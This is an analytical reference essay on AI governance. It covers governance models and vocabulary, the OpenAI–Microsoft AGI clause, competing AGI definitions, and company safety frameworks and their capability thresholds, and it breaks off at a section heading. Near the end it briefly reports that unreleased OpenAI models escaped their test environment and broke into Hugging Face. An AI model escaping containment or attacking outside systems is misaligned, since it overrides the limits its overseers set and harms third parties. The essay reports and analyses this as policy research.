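# Governing Transformative AI: Existing Models, Shared Terms and Gaps

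## What a governance model is, and how to test one

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, institutions and laws through which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from a company's internal rule on when to release a chatbot to a treaty between states. Much of the recent debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A recurring complaint in that debate is that nobody has an adequate model for governing such systems and that the people who discuss them do not share a vocabulary.

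Several sources make this complaint. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a 2025 proposal on a research forum, starts from the premise that there is no common idea of what success would look like. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, records one participant's lament that at least five years of discussion had produced no consensus on the right model. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an expert body set up by the UN Secretary-General, describes a "global governance deficit" and notes that the organisations writing technical standards for AI have no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency.

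The complaint combines three questions: whether institutions exist, whether they have the powers they need, and whether people use terms the same way.

On institutions the complaint is too strong. The UN advisers found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles already in circulation. Reach is another matter. They looked at seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN, and found that seven countries had joined all of them while 118 had joined none. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reviews a 600-page book on the subject by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, and credits Maas with showing that global AI governance is "not a blank page" but a fragmented and overlapping structure. (Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN advisers.)

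Powers are scarcer. Chesterman describes the international response as overwhelmingly non-binding, and a writer in Foreign Policy calls enforcement of the commitments from the Seoul AI summit shaky at best. Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes the shortage to the interests of the two leading countries. The United States can regulate its own companies at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even so, states hold more power than they use. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it extended its controls to the weights of some advanced models. The next administration kept the chip controls but declined to enforce the extension.

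In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. This ambiguity need not prevent policymaking. Maas points out that countries have environmental policies even though people disagree about the boundaries of "the environment". Ambiguity becomes a problem when a duty in a law or contract depends on the disputed term.

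### Basic terms

Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, distinguishes two senses of "governance". The descriptive sense covers the processes by which people make and implement decisions. The normative sense covers only good sets of such processes, meaning those that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The descriptive sense is more useful for comparing cases because it includes bad arrangements, which lets us ask what is wrong with them.

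Law consists of binding rules that courts can apply, whether they come from a legislature, earlier judgments or a treaty. Regulation is narrower than law. It involves a public authority setting rules for a particular activity, supervising it and penalising breaches. For example, a person injured by a defective product can often sue under general law even if no regulator oversees that product. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or state has no legal duty to keep. Breaking it damages the promiser's reputation but may have no other consequence. All of these are forms of governance, but a governance model is a specific, worked-out arrangement. It sets out which AI systems it covers, what it requires, how to check whether developers comply, who decides and enforces, to whom those people answer, and how the rules change.

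"Transformative AI" defines AI by its impact and leaves its design open. Not every definition requires an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an early research agenda for the field, applies the term to any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Maas notes a practical drawback of defining AI by impact: people may be able to confirm that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy, which is late for a regulator to act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though its exact meaning is disputed and, in one case, set by contract. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field.

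A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Maas identifies three ways to define frontier models in a rule, each with a weakness. The first is a threshold for training computation, such as 10^26 operations, but computation is an unstable proxy for danger. The second is a comparison with the best rival models, but a harmful model may then fall outside the rule simply because better ones have appeared. The third is a list of dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons, but this requires tests that can detect those capabilities in advance.

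The remaining terms are simpler.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI developer | A company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model |
| Threshold | A measurable line, in compute, revenue or capability, beyond which a duty applies |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards |
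| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves |
| Verification | Checking by an outside party that a developer or state is keeping a rule or promise |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems developing more capable successors with little or no human involvement |
| Regulatory capture | The shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry and not the public |
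| Preemption | The overriding of state law by federal law in the United States |

### Why AI strains ordinary regulation

Advanced AI weakens four conditions that regulators normally rely on: the product changes little for a few years, officials can inspect how the industry works, the territory has borders, and there is a record of past accidents.

Speed is the most familiar difficulty. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, told the ITU's meeting that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop, which he thought was far too long. The UN advisers expected their own survey of existing arrangements to be out of date within months.

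Chesterman stresses that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Most of the relevant expertise is also inside those companies, so a government that wants to set a sensible rule has to learn the facts from the businesses the rule will bind. This makes regulatory capture more likely, and Chesterman faults Maas's book for passing over capture too quickly. Regulation is also harder because people can use a model far from where its developer trained it, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can look for a more permissive country.

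The fourth difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows which harms to control. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing course is hard. As an example of acting too early, Chesterman says the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. As an example of acting too late, he says governments did little about social media for two decades and are now struggling with the results. Dafoe leans towards acting early, at least on institutions. He suggests that people may accept a fair rule for sharing future wealth more readily while they do not know who will hold it.

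Laws written early may use terms that later prove inadequate. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when a law targets a measurable proxy for what its drafters care about, and the proxy gradually stops matching that concern. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. The Outer Space Treaty's wording left a loophole instead. It banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically completing an orbit.

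*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from IGCC, a University of California institute, argues that the problem is not only one of timing. Earlier technologies such as aerospace had clear endpoints that institutions could organise around, whereas AI's direction depends on choices that nobody has yet made. On this view, governments lack something to steer as well as the tools for steering. That seems overstated, because a rule can apply to something a company does now, such as training a very large model or releasing one that failed a test, without any theory of where AI will end up. The argument does support having rules that people can revise quickly.

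Most of what AI does falls within existing jurisdictions and existing law, as Chesterman observes, and many of the gaps are mundane. Maritime law, for example, long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and legislators can amend a definition like that. Cases are harder when the regulator cannot see the hazard or cannot reach the company.

### Six questions

No standard test of a governance model exists, but several published accounts break governance into functions. Dafoe (2018) sketches four possible international bodies of increasing strength. The first would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance, judge breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would directly control the dangerous technology as a monopoly. The UN advisers arranged seven functions on a similar scale of institutional "hardness", from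 horizon scanning and building scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. The people they consulted thought that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for institutions with such functions had not yet been made.

Maas's second review, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the research literature into three kinds of work. The first clarifies the problem by asking how the technology may develop, who is likely to deploy it, and what stands in the way of rules. The second identifies options by asking which actors matter, what levers each holds, and how others might influence how those levers are used. The third proposes policies, from licensing to new international institutions. Maas says there is more organised work on describing the problem than on concrete proposals,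 which lends the original complaint some support.

The six questions below are this reference's own synthesis of all these accounts, and none of the writers cited has endorsed it.

1. Scope and trigger. Which systems, companies or uses does the arrangement cover, and what event brings a duty into force? A developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before training, whether the rule applies.

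2. What is required. Does the arrangement demand a particular act, such as running an evaluation or withholding a model, or only that a company have a policy and publish it?

3. How outsiders learn the facts. The sources might be company reports, audits, inspections, whistleblowers or a government's own tests. They differ in how far they depend on the developer's honesty.

4. Who can decide and compel. Dafoe's scale matters here, because a body may have authority to declare a breach and no means of stopping it.

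5. To whom the deciders answer. Dafoe wants institutions that resist "drift and hijacking", and lists the devices countries already use: elections, independent courts, divided powers, protected rights. The same question applies to a company's board and to an international panel on which most countries have no seat.

6. How the rules are revised. Someone must have authority to change a threshold or a test, and must be able to do so faster than the technology makes it obsolete. The computer export rule had a revision procedure and still fell behind.

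An arrangement that answers each question is a governance model. Deciding whether it is adequate for transformative AI also requires judging whether its answers would hold up against systems far more capable than those its drafters had in mind.

Civil aviation shows what full answers look like. Times Higher Education reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed testing AI models in the style of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer needs an FAA certificate before a new airliner design can enter service, and published airworthiness standards set out what the design must achieve. The FAA learns the facts from test flights, inspections and accident reports, while a separate board investigates crashes. The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet. It answers to Congress and the courts, and it can issue urgent orders between slower revisions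 of the rules. The system has still failed. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. The weakness was in the third answer, because the FAA depended on the manufacturer for the facts.

### Judging governance by its ends

A test of this kind examines a model's mechanisms. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) objects to starting there. It argues that most existing approaches are reactive and punitive, defending the status quo against a list of risks, and that the first question should be what technology is for. Its answer is human flourishing, from which it derives a political programme. In its view, people cannot flourish without autonomy, and autonomy requires democracy because it includes a share in making the rules one lives under as well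 as protection from interference. Autonomy also requires material security and an economy in which people keep a productive part. The paper calls the underlying philosophy power-sharing liberalism.

From this they draw six tasks for government: limiting harm, keeping new capabilities under human control, blocking bad actors, steering AI towards public goods, building up skilled staff, and investing in democracy's capacity to steer. They treat the dispute over whether to worry about present harms or future catastrophe as a problem of organisation, which governments can solve by leaving present harms to existing agencies and giving emerging capabilities to a new one.

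Their best argument against a purely mechanical test is that it can miss risks that arise from the interaction between a system and the institution around it. Suppose courts use a predictive system to help decide who gets bail. If its training data reflect racial bias, its recommendations will repeat that bias. This is a fault in the system's capabilities, and an evaluation before release could catch it. But judges may also come to hand over much of their own judgement to the system, and the public may lose faith in the courts. These harms could occur even if the system were perfectly accurate, so the evaluation would probably miss them.

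Flourishing is hard to use as a standard because people can claim that almost any arrangement serves it. An official deciding whether a developer may release a model needs something narrower. Allen and colleagues evidently see this, because their proposals for emerging capabilities are quite mechanical: licences for laboratories working on new capabilities, continuous evaluation, set criteria for deployment, and publicly owned computing power so that agencies can run tests without relying on the companies. These proposals answer the second, third and fourth questions.

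The objection still holds. Dafoe's strongest body, with a monopoly over the technology, would score very well on the power to compel, but it would also be a frightening concentration of power. The fifth question is meant to identify this problem and can reveal a regulator that is accountable to no one. It cannot show whether people in an economy full of capable machines would still have a say in how they live and work.

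## Defining AGI: the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The arrangement was a private contract, not a governance model, but it gave the definition of a disputed term commercial consequences. The companies had to settle what would trigger the AGI clause, who would decide, and how to change the terms as AI improved.

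### How the clause worked

The definition came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so someone would have to judge how near AGI is as well as whether it has arrived.

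In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the solution through successive posts on OpenAI's website. That July, the company said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft invested $1 billion. AGI would stay with OpenAI. The Reuters column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time. Microsoft was getting access to everything OpenAI seemed likely to build for years.

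Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's coverage of testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A Microsoft executive told the jury that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship.

As of late 2023, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system the board had judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so operationally specific but saw no legal obstacle. He was more worried that a nonprofit controlled a business in which Microsoft had a large commercial interest, and he expected a "big dispute" if the nonprofit was sincere about its mission. Another lawyer,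 Suzy Fulton, said one safeguard was that most of the directors were to hold no equity in the company.

That safeguard did not make the board secure. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and only one of the six directors kept a seat. As far as anyone has disclosed, the dispute was not about the AGI clause. Still, directors who tried to cut off Microsoft would have faced much the same pressure.

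By then the companies had also agreed on a more concrete, unpublished test. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this requirement was in addition to the capability test.

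The profit test makes sense as protection for an investor, since OpenAI could not withdraw its technology until it could pay its early backers in full. It makes much less sense as a definition of intelligence, because a mediocre system with a captive market might meet it and a brilliant one facing cheap competitors might not. The test also wasn't fully objective, since judging whether OpenAI was able to generate the profits required a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test probably delayed any declaration of AGI by years.

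Until October 2025, OpenAI could declare on its own that it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so prematurely. The two companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or what standard they would apply. In a joint statement the following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contract defined AGI and that the definition had not changed, but again they did not disclose it.

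The terms now in force date from 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Under the amended terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, largely confirmed this in September, when he told reporters at a press briefing that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

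| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not stated in the announcement |
| Other cloud companies | Microsoft had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI may sell every product through any cloud, but normally ships first on Microsoft's |
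| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

### What each side stood to gain

Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI. Its payments to Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, would have essentially stopped. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights, and OpenAI could have kept its research methods to itself. Because Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, it would have recovered something like 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying. Microsoft still had a strong reason to dispute a declaration.

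Both chief executives spoke somewhat dismissively of the term. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder reported. According to Reuters, Satya Nadella of Microsoft called AGI milestones "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10 percent. Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. The remark apparently did not count as a declaration of AGI, since the companies described the revenue share as unchanged the following February.

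Other industries have dealt with this problem. Reuters cites catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive payments in return for bearing the risk of a rare disaster. Early bonds were vaguely worded, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what their bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, in biotech mergers, a buyer may promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

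The AGI clause had versions of both solutions, but they were worse than the originals. The $100 billion profit figure was a number, like a wind speed. But wind causes the damage that the bonds insure against, while profit is only loosely related to what a model can do. The expert panel was an outside judge, like the drug regulator, but the regulator applies published standards to every company and isn't set up for a single deal.

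OpenAI may not have given up milestones of this kind. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and a further $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. The filings that GeekWire later examined contain two triggers that would compel Amazon to buy its remaining shares: a public offering and a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to pay. The filing redacts the definition of that event, so it may or may not refer to AGI. Altman has said that OpenAI no longer signs deals that stop when it reaches AGI, because he thinks AGI is near, but a deal that pays out on AGI would be consistent with that.

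The April 2026 terms are much clearer than the old ones, but they abandon the purpose of the original clause. OpenAI used to tell the public that Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI technologies and their governance to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. Most of this concession dates from October 2025, when the licence was first extended to models built after AGI. The original clause was a weak protection, since a handful of people under heavy pressure would have had to invoke it, but it was the only published term of the deal that reserved AGI for the nonprofit.

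### Rival definitions, and one model

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves but added "I think we're there." Four months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a process worth billions of dollars. Now Brockman could describe AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term. Developers' commercial motives extend well beyond this episode, but it is a clear example of a claim that became easier to make once it no longer had contractual consequences.

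OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. Constantin cites its definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which also appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Fortune describes a third version, a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. That version excludes manual work and only requires AI to match people, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform them and does not mention cognition. In 2024 OpenAI also adopted a five-level scale of progress that ends with AI doing the work of a whole organisation, and Fortune (2024) could not tell where superintelligence belonged on it.

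Maas's review of AI terms, written for the Institute for Law & AI, helps explain why one concept has been defined in so many ways. Maas sorts the terms by whether they describe a system's form (as "AGI" and "superintelligence" do), the scientific route to it, its effects on society, or particular capabilities that make it dangerous. He also distinguishes three purposes for defining AI: building it, studying its effects and regulating it. The charter's definition was a goal for people building AI, but OpenAI and Microsoft then used it as a legal trigger, which it was not designed to be.

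Four definitions from outside the contract differ widely. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in a 2016 essay. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone divided that idea into levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a numerical score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

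| Source | What counts | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Comparison with workers across the economy |
| Karnofsky | Bringing about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effects on society |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Practically irreversible change, at one of three levels | Breadth and depth of the effects |
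| Morris and colleagues | Matching a given percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks | A level from 0 to 5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A score out of 100 |

To make his definition easier to apply in advance, Karnofsky added more concrete conditions. One was AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Because people used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed a scale with three levels. AI is narrowly transformative if it changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, transformative if it changes society as broadly as electricity did, and radically transformative only if the change rivals the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition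 corresponds to the top level, and the looser usage in Dafoe's 2018 research agenda could fit a lower one.

Morris and colleagues measure performance and generality separately. A system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow. To get a general rating, a system must reach the level on most of a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. The ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This avoids one of the problems with the charter, which is that law or custom may keep AI out of a job it could do well. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging, and they thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

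Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies many human intelligence tests. They award up to ten points in each of ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A total score of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights rather than deriving them from evidence. Maas records a more basic objection, that the results of tests designed for people may not mean the same thing when a machine takes them.

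OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. The model also scores 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on that test, according to Fortune (2026).

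By Morris and colleagues' standard, Astra has a good claim to be AGI. Its results in mathematics and security are far above those of the median skilled adult, and it can use a computer to do many kinds of office work, so a rating of Competent seems justified. Whether it deserves Expert or higher depends on how well it performs ordinary tasks, and a developer's headline benchmarks provide little information about that.

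The same achievements count differently under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 had ten points out of ten for mathematics, so later progress on research-level problems adds nothing. It had seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect result would raise its total only from 57 to 60. The other 40 points are mostly in memory, vision, hearing and speed. Astra may have gained many of them, but a model that can solve problems professional mathematicians cannot would still fall short of 100 if it did not retain what it learned from one week to the next.

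A third answer, based on Karnofsky's main definition, is that it is too early to say. No transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet, and if one follows, historians will have to decide whether Astra or some other system caused it. Brockman's claim is closer to this definition than to the one in OpenAI's own charter. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that talk of an "era" is a historical claim, which is different from saying that someone tested Astra for AGI and it passed. Bauschard, a commentator on education, calls the model "proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not show that it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is the charter's test. That verdict seems right under the charter, especially if the work includes nursing and construction.

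An expert panel applying these definitions to the same model in September 2026 could therefore have reached three different conclusions from the same facts. Under the October 2025 terms, about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on which definition the panel used.

### When a defining term stops matching its aim

Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers more often use definitions based on human-like performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definitions may direct their attention to future threats. Maas also cites Murdick and colleagues, who found that the definition of "AI research" changes the measures people use to rank countries and laboratories.

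This matters in court because judges in many countries give a legal term its ordinary meaning unless the law says otherwise. If a legislature used "transformative AI" in a statute without defining it, a judge might not adopt Karnofsky's meaning or any other expert's.

A precise term can also fail. The American export controls on fast computers in the 1990s clearly defined which machines they covered, and speed was a reasonable proxy for military usefulness when officials first chose the limit. But chips were doubling in power nearly as often as officials revised the limit, which they did six times, about once every 20 months. The controls still restricted ordinary commercial machines, while adversaries could get as much computing power as they needed. Maas adds that the controls may even have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers.

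The AGI clause failed because nobody could apply its central term, though the term was broad enough to keep up with any technology. Maas borrows a list of requirements for legal definitions from the legal researcher Jonas Schuett: they should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He adds that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a given model will qualify. "AGI" is flexible but imprecise and gives developers little advance notice, while a limit on computer speed has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Legislators in the European Union and California have mostly preferred to risk inflexibility and rely on training compute, with some power to update the figures.

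Maas sees a use for the term "AGI" outside statutes. Several leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, so the public needs the term to ask whether it wants AGI built at all. Even people who think the companies will fail need it for this purpose. But he also warns that people tend to treat "real AGI" as always about to arrive and never as already in use. A law that took effect only when AGI arrived might therefore never take effect, while less general systems did the damage its drafters had feared.

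### Whether agreement needs shared terms

Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) attributes weak international action on AI partly to inconsistent definitions. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, others superintelligence, and others ordinary machine learning. The essay borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken this to having only the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. Without more specific terms, people will struggle to agree on which technologies need rules.

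Charlotte Stix and Maas replied to this sort of argument in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They used the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people endorse the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. They applied it to the split between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, arguing that both camps could support many of the same policies without first settling whose worry was more important. Similarly, under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries that claimed parts of the continent and countries that rejected those claims set the dispute aside, banned military bases and allowed one another to inspect their stations.

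The history of the AGI clause mostly supports Stix and Maas. OpenAI and Microsoft had a definition in their contract, which most governments lack, but this did not prevent years of tension. They reached stable terms by removing the word and agreeing on two dates, a percentage and a cap, without either company having to change its mind about what AGI is. This method works only for duties that can be defined without referring to AGI. A date cannot trigger a rule meant to apply when AI becomes capable enough, because it arrives whether or not a model is dangerous. Governments could agree to report all training runs above a certain size while disagreeing about AGI. If they promised to stop before AGI, however, their obligation would depend on what counts as AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft's contract did in 2019.

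The Foreign Policy essay's second argument is harder to answer. It is that the deeper disagreement is over how fast and how far AI will change the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" effect on the economy over decades, while Amodei expects AI to transform nearly every sector within a very short time. People with such different expectations can easily agree on light requirements such as reporting. But licensing or a halt to development would impose heavy burdens now, and someone with Acemoglu's expectations has little reason to accept them, however carefully the drafters define their terms.

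## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

A safety framework does not need the word "AGI", because its duties depend on particular dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Companies first did so voluntarily. Laws in California and the European Union now impose related duties on the largest developers, but the companies still set their own capability thresholds.

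### From a capability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of the usual sequence. OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. Three areas of capability meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement.

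OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category of risk. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert invent a highly dangerous new one.

Staff test each new frontier model against these thresholds, using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, shows how much judgement this involves. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold in biology. On 322 questions about failed virology experiments, Astra scored 56 percent. The pass mark was 31 percent, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41 percent, below the pass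 mark of 54. On a test of practical know-how, it scored 63 percent, below the pass mark of 80, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent. With that adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as having reached the High threshold.

A High rating means OpenAI needs safeguards before release. Some protect against malicious users, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts or limiting who gets access. Others protect against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm,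 but the framework does not quantify "sufficiently".

### Three vocabularies, one cyberattack

Anthropic's best-known term, AI Safety Level (ASL), describes safeguards. ASL-3, for example, includes security against theft of the model and filters that block requests for help with weapons. ASLs originally described models too, but Anthropic dropped that usage in October 2024. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, they describe only the protections Anthropic already has. The company found it too rigid to list controls in advance for more capable models, so it now sets out what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

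Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also included Tracked Capability Levels for some lesser but still significant harms. "Critical" means something different at OpenAI, where it is the higher of two thresholds. Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattack sounds closer to OpenAI's lower threshold, High, because it requires only that a model help enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

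Suppose that all three companies trained the same model, and that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | None for cyberattack |
| Duty during development | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, then apply them | Adequate security for the model weights | None specific to cyberattack |
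| Duty before public release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Safeguards and a written safety case that an internal body accepts | None specific to cyberattack |

The model would trigger a different duty at each company, and only OpenAI's framework would require a halt. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release, and explicitly exempts internal use and further development. It recommends moderate security for such a model, intended to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that automated defences could adapt if someone stole the model, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation.

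Anthropic's table of thresholds covers two grades of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. A very capable hacking model might still cross one of the other thresholds, especially if Anthropic relied on it for its own research, and Anthropic has other policies outside this framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but a company can drop a practice more easily than a published commitment.

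Google DeepMind's exemption for internal use looks hard to defend after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google DeepMind has a separate rule that covers risky internal uses of models that might evade oversight, but the company applies it to a model's ability to undermine human control, not to its skill at hacking.

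### Promises to pause

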